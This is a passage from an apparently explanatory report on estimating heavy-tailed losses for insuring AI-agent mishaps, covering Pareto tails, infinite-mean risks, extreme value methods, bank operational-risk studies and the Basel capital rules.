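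Opdyke separates this approximation error from model error, which comes from choosing the wrong distribution, and from sampling error, which comes from having few losses to fit. Approximation error is the easiest to remove because a long enough simulation can remove it. For AI agents, the other two errors are much larger.

### What a decade of records would show

The example's expected loss of $6 million a year depends heavily on events that few insurers would ever see.

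| Events costing more than | Share of events | Average interval | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 6.3% | 2 months | 63% |
| $1 million | 0.4% | 2.5 years | 40% |
| $10 million | 0.025% | 40 years | 25% |
| $100 million | 0.0016% | 630 years | 16% |

An insurer that recorded every event for ten years would have about 1,000 losses on file, far more than anyone has published for AI agents. Losses above $10 million account for a quarter of the expected cost, but there is a 78 percent chance that the file would contain none. In about five decades out of six, the average annual loss would be below the true mean of $6 million. The median decade averages about $4.6 million a year, so an insurer that set its premium at the average of its own records would typically charge 23 percent too little, before expenses. In the other sixth of decades, a very large loss pushes the average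 above the true mean, sometimes to many times its value.

Longer records improve the estimate of the average loss slowly. When the variance of losses is finite, four times as much data halves the typical error in the average. For Pareto losses with α = 1.2, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, or 640 years at this volume. An analyst won't see this problem in the standard deviation of the recorded losses, because any finite list of losses has a finite variance, even though the true variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. The sample variance usually looks reassuring until the next very large loss.

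A large loss is also a poor guide to the size of the next one. Events that exceed $10 million cost $60 million on average, and those that exceed $100 million cost $600 million on average. If the worst agent incident so far had cost $10 million, treating that as the worst case would leave out most of the range of possible serious losses.

### When the mean is infinite

If we group the example's events into bands whose upper limit is ten times the lower one, such as $10,000 to $100,000 and $100,000 to $1 million, each band contributes 63 percent as much to the expected cost as the band before it, so the total is finite. At α = 1, every band contributes the same amount, and the total grows without limit as bands are added. At α = 0.8, each band contributes 58 percent more than the one before it, because the cost of events rises faster than their probability falls.

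Distributions with an infinite mean are easy to produce. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the example of the reciprocal of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its mean is infinite because numbers close to zero have enormous reciprocals. Every individual value is finite, and so is the value at risk at any confidence level below 100%, but expected shortfall is infinite.

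Hernández and colleagues work through the Lévy distribution (α = 1/2), which can be solved exactly. The sum of N such losses has the same distribution as a single loss multiplied by N². The total of 100 losses is therefore distributed like one loss multiplied by 10,000, and their average like one loss multiplied by 100. Because the average tends to grow with N, collecting more records doesn't make it more accurate.

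When a single loss dominates the total, pooling can fail to reduce risk. Suppose ten identical insurers agree to share all their losses equally. Each now pays a tenth of every loss but shares in ten times as many. A loss must be ten times as large to cost a member as much as before, and under a Pareto tail with index α such losses are 10^α times rarer. The chance that a single loss costs a member more than some large amount is therefore multiplied by 10 × 10^(−α), or 10^(1 − α). Sharing lowers this chance by 37 percent for α = 1.2, leaves it unchanged for α = 1, and raises it by 58 percent for α = 0.8.

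Value at risk changes in the same direction. With α = 1.2, the single-loss formula gives each insurer $147 million alone and $100 million in the pool. With α = 0.8 and the same minimum loss, the figures are about $18 billion alone and $32 billion in the pool. In the second case, an insurer that signed up more customers to make agent risk manageable would need more capital per policy with each customer it added. This happens even if all losses are independent, so it is a separate problem from one faulty model harming many customers at once.

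An insurer also cannot dilute a risk that has an infinite mean by adding safer business. The heaviest tail determines the tail of the total, so a portfolio of ordinary database deletions has an infinite mean if it includes even one type of event with an infinite mean.

### Real tails or artefacts of the data

Banks faced this question first. In a 2004 study for the Bank of Italy, Moscadelli fitted heavy-tailed distributions to losses for 2001 that the Basel Committee had collected from banks. Böcker and Klüppelberg report that his estimates of α ranged from roughly 0.7 to 1.7, so some of the fitted distributions had no finite mean. They found the evidence convincing and built a model that does not require a finite mean. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examined what such fits would mean for diversification, extreme value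 theory and risk management generally. If the fits were right, a bank could not assume that combining separate business lines would reduce the capital it needed.

Later work suggests that some of these fits may not describe a real risk. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, point out that studies of individual banks' losses found a finite mean and an infinite variance, while data pooled from many banks may not have a finite mean. Pooling alone can create this difference. Suppose each firm's losses are exponential, but the firms differ in size, and the reciprocal of their average loss follows a gamma distribution with shape 0.8. If every firm contributes equally many events, the pooled losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, even though no firm has a heavy tail. An analyst who applied that fit to one firm would badly overstate its risk,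 but the heavy tail would be real for an insurer that covered all the firms.

A list that mixed deletions at small start-ups with intrusions at large companies would have the same problem. An analyst would need to know how much of the spread in losses came from the size of the victims before using the list's tail index.

A few extreme losses can also drive the result. Horbenko and colleagues note that in a sample of 5,000 losses, five extraordinary ones that will never recur are enough to make the observed 99.9th percentile meaningless. Fitting a Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood, the standard method, does not solve this, because a single observation can still have unlimited influence on the fit. They propose robust methods that limit this influence. But nobody can reliably tell whether an extreme loss was a freak event or a sign of losses to come. Limiting its influence is sensible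 if it was a freak event, but underweights the most important evidence if similar losses will recur.

Another objection is that losses must have an upper limit, even if their distribution is heavy-tailed below it, because no company can lose more than exists. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* assumes losses have a remote but finite upper bound, and transforms them smoothly into an unbounded "dual" distribution to which standard heavy-tail methods apply. Converting the results back gives a finite expected shortfall, which a bank can use to set capital. *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, by contrast, defends models with an infinite mean as particularly useful for catastrophic and operational risks.

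The two positions differ less for pricing than they seem to. A bound makes the expected loss finite, but if α is below 1, the expected loss depends mainly on how high the bound is. In the example with α = 0.8, capping each loss at $1 billion gives an expected annual loss of about $46 million, while a cap of $10 billion gives $75 million. No one could tell from records of ordinary mishaps which cap is right.

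## Estimating a tail from a few large losses

The capital an insurer needs depends heavily on the tail index α, and only the few largest losses provide much information about it. Ames and colleagues note that banks had to estimate a once-in-1,000-years total when many of them had no more than 10 or 15 years of data. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for such extrapolation. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) uses the theory's best-known method, peaks over threshold, to predict events more severe than any on record.

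### The shape that tails share

The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem describes the amounts by which losses above a threshold u exceed it. As u rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches a member of one family, the generalized Pareto distribution. This holds for essentially all the common continuous distributions in actuarial work, whether or not they have heavy tails. Similarly, averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual quantities are distributed.

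Under a generalized Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss already above u exceeds it by more than y is

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). When ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit.

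In the earlier Pareto portfolio, with a $10,000 minimum and α = 1.2, the excesses over $100,000 follow this formula exactly, with ξ = 0.83 and β of about $83,000. Most other distributions only approach it. The theorem gives the form of the tail, but the analyst still has to choose a high enough u and estimate ξ and β.

### Peaks over threshold

Suppose n losses are on file and k of them exceed u. The analyst fits ξ and β to the k excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable. The fraction k/n estimates the chance that a loss exceeds u in the first place. Multiplying the two parts gives the tail of the severity distribution:

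P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Setting this equal to 1 − q and solving for x gives the amount that a single loss stays below with probability q:

x_q = u + (β/ξ) × [((n/k) × (1 − q))^(−ξ) − 1]

For a yearly total at level p, the single-loss approximation replaces 1 − q with (1 − p)/E[N].

Moscadelli, in *The modelling of operational risk*, applied the method to more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks and found that it described the largest losses well. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* reprints his figures for asset management, where 107 of 1,109 losses exceeded a threshold of €235,000 and the fit gave ξ = 0.85 and β = €314,000. With q = 0.99, the formula gives €2.4 million, a level that about 11 of the 1,109 losses should exceed. With q = 0.999, it gives €17.8 million, which about one loss should exceed. The formula can also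 produce a figure for q = 0.99999, where there are no data.

### The Hill estimator

A simpler method estimates α directly. If losses above u follow a power law, the logarithm of X/u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator therefore averages these logarithms over the k losses above the threshold and takes the reciprocal:

α̂ = k / [ln(X1/u) + … + ln(Xk/u)]

Suppose five losses of $120,000, $150,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $1 million exceed a threshold of $100,000. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold average 0.99, so the estimate of α is about 1.0.

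Analysts usually repeat the calculation for many values of k and plot the results. A flat stretch in this Hill plot suggests that the power law holds there. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* gives the example of the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where the plot levels off at around the top 5 percent of losses and α is about 0.85. A Hill plot of AT&T's stock data has no flat stretch, so any estimate from it depends on which k the analyst chooses.

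### Where to set the threshold

For most distributions, the generalized Pareto shape is exact only in the limit as the threshold rises. A low threshold biases the fit by including losses that don't yet follow that shape, while a high threshold leaves too few losses to fit. The table shows both problems for a file of 1,000 losses, or ten years of the example portfolio. The third column gives the standard error, the typical size of the random error, if the losses are Pareto with α = 1.2. The last column gives the value the Hill estimator would converge to with unlimited data if the losses instead followed the earlier lognormal distribution with σ = 2.

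| Losses used | Number | Standard error of α (Pareto) | Hill estimate of α (lognormal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 500 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Top 20% | 200 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Top 5% | 50 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| Top 1% | 10 | 0.38 | 1.48 |

A lognormal distribution has a finite mean and variance, and its tail is lighter than any power law. Yet an analyst who used the top half or the top fifth of the losses would conclude that the mean was infinite. In the top 5 percent, the lognormal losses look just like those in the Pareto portfolio. Extrapolating from that 5 percent would give a once-in-1,000-years loss of about $270 million, but the correct figure for this lognormal is $41 million.

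Common rules of thumb use the top 5 percent of losses, or somewhere between the top 1 and 5 percent. One way to check the threshold is to raise it and re-estimate ξ. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above one threshold, it holds above every higher one with the same ξ, so an estimate that drifts as the threshold rises suggests that the starting threshold was too low. Another check plots the average excess against the threshold, which should give a straight line. This check fails when the mean is infinite, because the average excess is then infinite too, so it is least useful for the heaviest tails.

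Some analysts try to correct the bias instead. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007), in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, studied six large banks with one year of losses each. Fits to all of a bank's losses gave values of ξ between 0.87 and 1.28, which they considered implausibly high. They then fitted a line to Hill estimates of ξ at different values of k and extended it back to k = 0, because the Hill estimator's bias in small samples grows roughly in proportion to k. This gave values between 0.50 and 0.86, which imply a finite mean at every bank.

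They judged that these results did not depend much on how many losses they used. That seems doubtful for the six banks combined, where ξ fell from 0.68 with the 140 largest losses to 0.31 with the 35 largest, so α rose from about 1.5 to 3.3. They also could not reject a thin-tailed distribution at any of the six banks.

### What fifty losses can establish

Suppose an insurer has 50 losses from the example portfolio, half a year's worth, and somehow knows that they follow a Pareto distribution with a $10,000 minimum. It can use every loss and doesn't have to choose a threshold, so its position is better than any real insurer's. If the estimate of α is 1.2, the standard error is

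α/√k = 1.2/√50 ≈ 0.17

The 95 percent interval runs from 0.87 to 1.53, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With 100 events a year, the single-loss formula puts the once-in-1,000-years loss at $147 million using the central estimate, about $18 million using the top of the interval, and about $6 billion using the bottom. The true loss could therefore plausibly be an eighth of the central figure or forty times it.

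The estimate of the expected loss is no more reliable. The expected loss is $2.9 million a year if α is 1.53 and $6 million if α is 1.2, but infinite if α is 1 or less, and the interval for α includes such values. An insurer could not set a premium from these 50 losses without assuming that the expected loss is finite.

More data would improve the estimates only slowly. The insurer would need about 140 losses before an interval for the tail index centred on 1.2 excluded an infinite mean. Estimating the once-in-1,000-years loss to within a factor of two would take about 740 losses. Estimating it to within 10 percent would take about 39,000 losses, or nearly four centuries of records.

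These figures depend on the power law holding from the smallest loss upwards. If it holds only for the top 5 percent, the insurer needs ten years of records to collect 50 usable losses, all above about $121,000. The same interval for α then puts the once-in-1,000-years loss between $31 million and $2.2 billion. This range is narrower because the extrapolation starts from a higher point, but collecting the data takes twenty times as long.

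Fitting the generalized Pareto distribution adds further uncertainty, because the analyst also has to estimate β. Horbenko and colleagues' formulas imply a standard error for ξ of (1 + ξ)/√k. With 50 losses and ξ = 0.83, the interval for α runs from about 0.75 to 3.1, which includes values that make the mean infinite and values that make even the variance finite. For Moscadelli's asset management losses, which came from many banks and included 107 above the threshold, the same calculation gives an interval from 0.83 to 2.0.

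In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9 percent standard with the internal or external data then available. They found many of the problems insurmountable and recommended changing the regulations.

Ames and colleagues suggest two such changes. Regulators could set the shape of the severity distribution and leave each bank to fit only the scale. Or banks could estimate a less extreme percentile, such as the 95th, and multiply it by a factor that regulators choose. Either change would make capital figures more stable, but regulators would still have to choose α, directly in the first case and through the multiplier in the second. In the Pareto example, the once-in-1,000-years loss is 26 times the once-in-20-years loss if α is 1.2, 13 times if α is 1.53, and 91 times if α is 0.87.

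### One dataset and three capital figures

Sampling error can be just as serious with a lognormal distribution, as Ames and colleagues show using real losses from a large, unnamed US bank. Besides σ, the lognormal has a parameter μ that sets the general level of losses. For each pair of values, an analyst can calculate the likelihood, which measures how well the pair accounts for the recorded losses. Ames and colleagues compare searching for the pair with the highest likelihood to climbing a hill.

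With good data, the hill has one sharp peak, but at this bank it had a long, nearly flat ridge. Along the ridge, μ fell as σ rose, so typical losses became smaller and extreme losses larger, while the fit to the recorded losses hardly changed. The bank's required capital was $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion, depending on the point on the ridge, and the data gave almost no reason to prefer one figure. Ames and colleagues say this is a realistic example, and that small changes in the data can be enough to move a bank from one figure to another.

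De Fontnouvelle and colleagues had a similar problem with the lognormal. At three of their six banks, the best fit implied an average loss of less than one dollar, although the banks had been asked only for losses above €10,000. Without the smaller losses, the data barely constrain the lower part of the curve, so μ can be absurdly low even when the curve fits the larger losses well.

### The influence of the largest loss

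In the five-loss example, the Hill estimate of α was about 1.0. It would have been 0.69 if the largest loss had been $10 million instead of $1 million. In a larger file, one loss has less influence on α, but extrapolation magnifies its effect. For the insurer with 50 losses and an estimated α of 1.2, the largest loss would typically be around $425,000. If that loss were ten times as large, the estimate of α would fall only to 1.14, but the estimated once-in-1,000-years loss would rise from $147 million to $250 million. Without that loss, the estimate would be $74 million, about half the original figure.

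Taking logarithms reduces the influence of a very large loss on the fit but does not cap it. The robust estimators of Horbenko and colleagues use every loss but cap the influence each one can have. Deleting the largest losses instead would make the tail look too light even if the model were correct. A very large loss is not necessarily an outlier, and a robust method need not reduce its weight if it fits the pattern of the other losses.

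The ceiling makes the estimate somewhat less precise when the losses follow a generalized Pareto distribution. In that case, maximum likelihood is more accurate for large samples, because a robust estimator uses less of the information in the most extreme losses.

A robust fit can produce a heavier tail than maximum likelihood. Horbenko and colleagues tested their methods on 500 publicly reported asset management losses above $1.6 million. Maximum likelihood gave ξ = 1.28, while two robust estimators gave 1.43 and 1.52. The robust estimates raised the value at risk by 28 and 48 percent, so switching to them would not have lowered a bank's capital. All three fits imply an infinite mean loss.

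### Tail shapes for banks and cyber losses

An insurer with few losses of its own might borrow α from a related field. Operational losses at banks are the most studied candidate. Moscadelli's estimates of ξ exceeded 1 in six of eight business lines, with a maximum of 1.39. The corresponding values of α run from 0.72 to 1.18, a narrower range than Böcker and Klüppelberg attribute to him. Later accounts also disagree about how many of the business lines had an α significantly below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* counts two, while *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* counts three: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement.

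Moscadelli pooled losses across banks, while de Fontnouvelle and colleagues analysed six banks from the same data collection separately. The difference between their results is consistent with the earlier point that pooling firms of different sizes can make a tail look heavier. But the lower estimates of ξ also depend on the bias correction, so pooling may not explain all of the difference.

Estimates for cyber losses are even more extreme. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* cites studies from 2019 and 2020 that put α between 0.6 and 0.7. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), Malavasi, Peters and colleagues started with a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events between 2008 and 2020. Only 3,792 of them, less than 3 percent, had both a recorded monetary loss and the company details the study needed. Their Hill estimates of α were mostly below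 0.5, and they concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

The next table applies these estimates to the example portfolio, keeping its $10,000 minimum and 100 events a year. The last column shows the amount that the year's largest loss exceeds once in 1,000 years.

| Data | Number of losses | α | Once-in-1,000-years loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 banks, by business line | more than 47,000 | 0.72 to 1.18 | $180 million to $89 billion |
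| Six banks, bias-corrected | 30 to 200 largest per bank | 1.2 to 2.0 | $3 million to $200 million |
| Public asset management losses | 500 | 0.66 to 0.78 | $25 billion to $400 billion |
| Cyber, 2019 and 2020 studies | not given | 0.6 to 0.7 | $140 billion to $2.2 trillion |
| Cyber, 2008 to 2020 | 3,792 | below 0.5 | more than $100 trillion |

The last figure is close to the annual output of the world economy, so nobody should extrapolate that estimate of α literally. The estimate may also be too low. Malavasi and colleagues calculated Hill estimates over a range of thresholds, and the lognormal example shows how low thresholds can make a moderate tail appear to have an infinite mean. When they fitted generalized Pareto distributions, they chose the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the fit. Such a test rarely rejects a fit in small categories, and for most types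 of event they used all or nearly all of the losses.

The mean may be finite even when the estimate of α is below 1. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that infinite-mean models fit several real datasets better, but that nobody can be certain such a model generated the data. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* simulated 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8 and a cap of 100 million. Standard fits gave an α of about 0.8, which would imply an infinite mean if there were no cap, even though the cap made the true mean 5,940. The simulated losses averaged only 3,516.

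The cyber losses most relevant to AI agents are probably those from companies' own technical errors. Malavasi and colleagues list 57 losses from mistakes in configuring or installing systems and 39 from errors in processing, such as software bugs. The processing errors cost $86 million on average, but half of them cost less than $2.6 million. An insurer that used the processing errors to price agent mishaps would be relying on 39 losses in twelve years, nearly all of them from before companies used AI agents.

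## How the choice of severity distribution changes the answer

Even an insurer with thousands of losses on file has to choose a family of distributions for them, such as the Pareto or the lognormal. More records reduce the sampling error within a family but help much less in choosing one, because two families can fit the same records and still give different probabilities for losses larger than any recorded.

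### Two curves through the same points

In the Pareto portfolio with a $10,000 minimum and α = 1.2, half of all events cost less than about $17,800, and 99 in 100 cost less than about $464,000. A lognormal distribution with σ = 1.4 matches both figures. With 100 events a year, the two distributions compare as follows.

| Share of events that cost more | Average interval | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
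| 50% | 1 week | $17,800 | $17,800 |
| 10% | 5 weeks | $68,000 | $107,000 |
| 1% | 1 year | $464,000 | $464,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 years | $3.2 million | $1.4 million |
| 0.01% | 100 years | $21.5 million | $3.3 million |
| 0.001% | 1,000 years | $147 million | $7 million |

The average event costs $60,000 under the Pareto and about $48,000 under the lognormal, so the expected annual losses are $6 million and $4.8 million respectively. An insurer could cover that difference with a margin in the premium. The distributions differ far more in the last row, where the single loss that sets the once-in-1,000-years total is 21 times as large under the Pareto. With the rest of the year's losses added, the total is $152 million under the Pareto and about $12 million under the lognormal.

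An analyst with complete records could tell these two curves apart by their small losses, since about a third of the lognormal losses fall below $10,000 and none of the Pareto losses do. But a good fit to small losses doesn't show how large losses behave, because large losses may follow a different formula. If the smallest 99 percent of losses followed the Pareto curve exactly and the top 1 percent followed the lognormal, the once-in-1,000-years event would still cost $7 million, as under the lognormal alone, instead of the Pareto's $147 million.

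### Why a good fit proves little

Analysts usually choose between distributions with a goodness-of-fit test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of the most popular, compares the share of recorded losses below each amount with the share that the fitted curve predicts. It rejects the curve if the largest gap exceeds roughly 1.36/√n, where n is the number of losses.

The pure Pareto and the version with a lognormal tail never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small with the test would take about 480,000 losses, or 4,800 years of records. If the test used only losses above $464,000, the largest gap would be 20 percentage points and about 50 losses would be enough to detect it, but collecting them would still take about 50 years.

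Other tests, such as the Anderson-Darling test, help by giving more weight to the tails. But no test can compare the curves at loss sizes where the data contains no losses, and the once-in-1,000-years figure is nearly always in that range.

### Seven banks and ten ways to model them

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dutta and Perry (2006) measured how much the choice of severity distribution matters, using loss data that US regulators had collected from 23 banks in 2004. They kept the seven banks with at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more. The excluded banks had a median of fewer than 200 losses, which Dutta and Perry considered too few for a meaningful capital estimate from a bank's own data.

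For each bank, they fitted a range of severity distributions, including three thin-tailed ones (exponential, gamma and Weibull) and several heavy-tailed ones, such as the lognormal and the generalized Pareto. They combined each distribution with Poisson loss counts, simulated a million years, and took the 99.9th percentile of the annual total loss as the capital estimate. They also tried the peaks-over-threshold method, and drawing at random from the recorded losses instead of fitting a curve.

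Their preferred candidate was the g-and-h distribution, which starts from a number Z drawn from a standard bell curve and stretches it:

X = A + B × [(e^(gZ) − 1)/g] × e^(hZ²/2)

In the g-and-h distribution, A sets the location, B sets the scale, g makes the distribution lopsided, and h makes the tail heavier. When h = 0, the distribution is a shifted lognormal. When h is above 0, the tail behaves roughly like a power law with α = 1/h.

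Dutta and Perry judged each method by whether it fit the data, gave realistic capital, had features logically consistent with losses, could handle varied data, and was simple, in that order of importance. They called capital realistic if it was below 3 percent of the bank's total assets.

Goodness-of-fit tests rejected the thin-tailed distributions at virtually every bank. Many heavy-tailed distributions passed but gave absurd capital estimates. Peaks over threshold, fitted to the top 5 percent of losses, produced capital larger than the bank's total assets at three of the seven banks, and some estimates in the study exceeded 10,000 times assets. The tests did not help to choose the threshold either, because almost every threshold tried in the study passed.

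Dutta and Perry, in *An Appendix to A Tale of Tails*, give results by business line. In retail banking, the median capital estimates were:

| Method | Banks modelled | Banks where it fit | Median capital, % of total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Drawing from recorded losses | 6 | 6 (by construction) | 0.05 |
| g-and-h | 6 | 6 | 0.11 |
| Lognormal | 6 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Generalized Pareto, all losses | 6 | 3 | 0.63 |
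| Generalized Pareto, top 10% | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Generalized Pareto, top 5% | 4 | 4 | 13.76 |

The last two rows both use peaks over threshold on the same four banks. Moving the threshold from the top 10 percent of losses to the top 5 percent raised the median twentyfold, and both versions fit at all four banks.

For whole banks, the g-and-h gave realistic capital at all seven, with a median of 0.79 percent of assets. Dutta and Perry concluded that a single distribution can describe operational losses, and that the other distributions failed more because of the models than because of the data. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they checked the fit of the g-and-h only by eye, on plots of predicted against recorded losses. They adjusted the fitting points until the plot looked at least as good as that of a distribution that had passed a formal test, and they did not test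 the g-and-h on later losses.

The second criterion is also partly circular. The 3 percent limit was about eight times the median capital that banks using their own models had already reported, so a method passed if its estimate was not wildly different from existing ones. This check makes sense for a bank because its total assets are known and its competitors also hold capital. An insurer of AI agents has no such benchmark for how large a once-in-1,000-years loss should be.

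The parameter table in the appendix may contain a mistake. For execution and process failures, the category of bank losses that most resembles agent mishaps, it lists h between 0.98 and 0.997 at six of seven banks. The mean is infinite at h = 1, so these values imply a finite but extremely large mean, which is inconsistent with the modest capital figures for the same category.

The six-bank study by de Fontnouvelle, Jordan and Eric Rosengren had more reassuring results, with estimates consistent with the capital figures that some large banks had disclosed. But methods that passed the same tests could also produce implausible estimates.

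### Basel II and the end of banks' own models

Banks used these methods to calculate regulatory capital for about a decade. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, introduced capital requirements for operational risk in the Basel II rules of 2004. Under the simplest option, a bank held capital equal to 15 percent of its average gross income. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, it could use its own model to estimate the annual loss at the 99.9 percent level.

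National regulators decided how strongly to encourage modelling. Sands, Liao and Ma (2016) report in *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* that most of the largest US banks used their own models to set capital, while all but one of the largest UK banks used a fixed share of income. They estimate that the world's 30 most systemically important banks held about $411 billion of equity against operational risk.

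In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the modelling option. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) gives two main reasons. Modelling was inherently complex, and banks did it in so many different ways that nobody could compare the results. Together, these problems had made reported risk vary more between banks and had eroded confidence in their capital ratios. Neither reason depends on whether the estimates were too high or too low, which nobody could have established from a decade of losses.

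The replacement was a formula with two inputs. One is a charge based on the size of the business, drawn from the bank's accounts. The other, the loss component, is a weighted sum of the bank's average annual losses over ten years. In the 2016 version, ordinary losses counted 7 times, those above €10 million 14 times, and those above €100 million 19 times. Writing B for the business charge and L for the loss component, in millions of euros, the capital for all but the smallest banks was

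110 + (B − 110) × ln(e − 1 + L/B)

If L equals B, the logarithm is 1 and the capital is B. Suppose a bank's charge and loss component are both €260 million. A single loss of €200 million adds €20 million to its ten-year average, which raises L by 19 times that, or €380 million. Because of the logarithm, capital rises only to about €325 million. Ten years later the loss drops out of the average and capital falls again, whether or not the bank has fixed the cause.

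Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, argued for keeping internal models and standardising how banks build them. They pointed out that the standardized formula was derived from the loss distribution approach. For an earlier version, the Committee had fitted four severity distributions to data from many banks, calculated the 99.9 percent loss with the single-loss approximation, and looked for a formula based on accounting figures that reproduced the results. In their view, this assumes that all banks draw losses from one common distribution, whatever their business or country.

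Their main objection was that the formula would be unstable and insensitive to risk. They simulated 1,000 years of losses for three imaginary banks whose underlying risk never changed, and found that a bank's capital could more than double from one year to the next. One bank could therefore be required to hold more than twice as much capital as another with identical risk. The example is somewhat extreme, because all three banks had a business indicator of €2 billion and the large swings occurred at the one that lost an average of €769 million or more a year. At the bank with the smallest losses, capital stayed within about 4 percent of its average in the milder of two test cases.

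Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) disputed the Committee's case by its own criterion, finding that capital under the formula generally varied more across banks than capital from models fitted to loss data. Sands and colleagues, who also criticised the models, thought the formula would only make banks appear comparable, since two banks with equal requirements could have very different risks. These are serious objections to the formula, but they don't make the 99.9 percent estimates reliable. In simulations by Peters and colleagues, raising σ for the rare large losses from 2.5 to 2.8 increased the largest bank's true 99.9 percent loss from €14.6 billion to €42 billion. No bank has enough large losses to distinguish reliably between those two values of σ.

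The Committee adopted a simpler version of the formula in December 2017, with a loss component of 15 times average annual losses, and let national regulators ignore that component. The EU has applied the standard since January 2025, and the UK has scheduled it for January 2027. Both chose to ignore a bank's loss history, so only the size of its business affects the charge.

The US is further behind. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), regulators made a first attempt in July 2023 and issued a second full proposal on 19 March 2026. The OCC (2026), one of the three agencies involved, describes the new operational risk charge as based on a bank's business volume. In June four industry groups complained that overlap with the regulators' stress tests would leave banks holding too much capital for operational risk. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that the Federal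 Reserve's vice chair for supervision told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

The US proposal would still let banks use internal models for market risk, with approval, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). Market risk is probably treated differently from operational risk because a market risk model can be proved wrong sooner. If a bank estimates the trading loss that it should exceed on one day in 100, it should see two or three such days a year, and ten would show that the model was wrong. But an estimate of the once-in-1,000-years operational loss could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades without anyone noticing.

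### What the partial remedies achieve

An analyst who can't choose between two distributions could average them. If the Pareto and the lognormal from the earlier example get equal weight, the once-in-1,000-years event costs about $82 million. It costs about $22 million with 10 percent of the weight on the Pareto, and about $134 million with 90 percent. The result depends on this weight because nearly all of the extreme losses come from the Pareto. Analysts usually set the weights by how well each curve fits the data, so they still face the original problem of deciding between the two curves. Averaging does at least include the heavier tail in the estimate.

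A regulator could instead set the shape of the distribution, as Ames and colleagues suggested for banks. If the regulator fixes α at 1.2, an insurer only has to estimate how often losses exceed $100,000. With 50 such losses on file, the sampling error in its once-in-1,000-years figure is about a quarter in either direction. But if α is really 0.9, every insurer's figure will be wrong for the same reason. Ames and colleagues argue that bank regulators are well placed to choose the shape because they can see data from every bank, but no regulator has comparable data on AI agents.

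The other suggestion was to scale up a less extreme percentile. The total that the example portfolio exceeds once in 20 years is similar under the two distributions, at about $10 million for the Pareto and $7 million for the lognormal. But to reach the 99.9 percent total, that figure must be multiplied by about 15 under the Pareto and by less than 2 under the lognormal.

The most candid option is to report a range, in this case $12 million to $152 million. The range still depends on which distributions the analyst considered, and including one with α below 1 would push the upper end into the billions. A range this wide can't determine how much capital to hold, but it can show that a decision should not rest on the estimate.

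### What may survive

The two distributions diverge gradually as the return period lengthens. Their once-in-10-years totals are about $7.3 million for the Pareto and a little over $6 million for the lognormal, a difference that an insurer can tolerate. Their once-in-100-years totals are $26 million and about $9 million. They differ by a factor of twelve only at the regulatory standard of once in 1,000 years.

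Real losses show a similar pattern. Using the g-and-h distribution, Dutta and Perry estimated an average annual loss of between 0.05 and 0.09 percent of assets for the middle half of their banks. In the simulations by Peters and colleagues, the change in σ that nearly tripled the 99.9 percent loss raised the average by 43 percent.

The mean is less sensitive to the choice of severity distribution than the extreme percentiles are, but it can still change substantially. In Dutta and Perry's study, the peaks-over-threshold method implied an infinite average loss at more than half of the banks. In the Pareto example, the most expensive 1 percent of events account for 46 percent of the expected loss, and replacing only those with the lognormal tail lowers the average from $60,000 to about $41,000. An estimate of the mean is reliable only if events too rare to appear in the records contribute little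 to it.

An insurer can cap its losses by contract. If it pays at most $1 million per event, its expected annual payout is $4.0 million under the Pareto and $4.6 million under the lognormal. With this limit, the lighter-tailed lognormal costs the insurer slightly more because it has more losses of around $100,000. The limit makes the coverage much easier to price, but the customer or whoever else was harmed bears the losses above it. These losses are 3 percent of the expected cost under the lognormal and 33 percent under the Pareto.

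## Losses that never reach the database

A severity curve fitted to recorded losses describes only those losses, which can differ a lot from the losses that occurred. For example, an insurance policy might have a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. A customer who loses $10,000 has no reason to make a claim, so the insurer has no record of the loss. A $5 million loss is recorded as a payment at the limit, which shows only that the loss was at least about $1 million.

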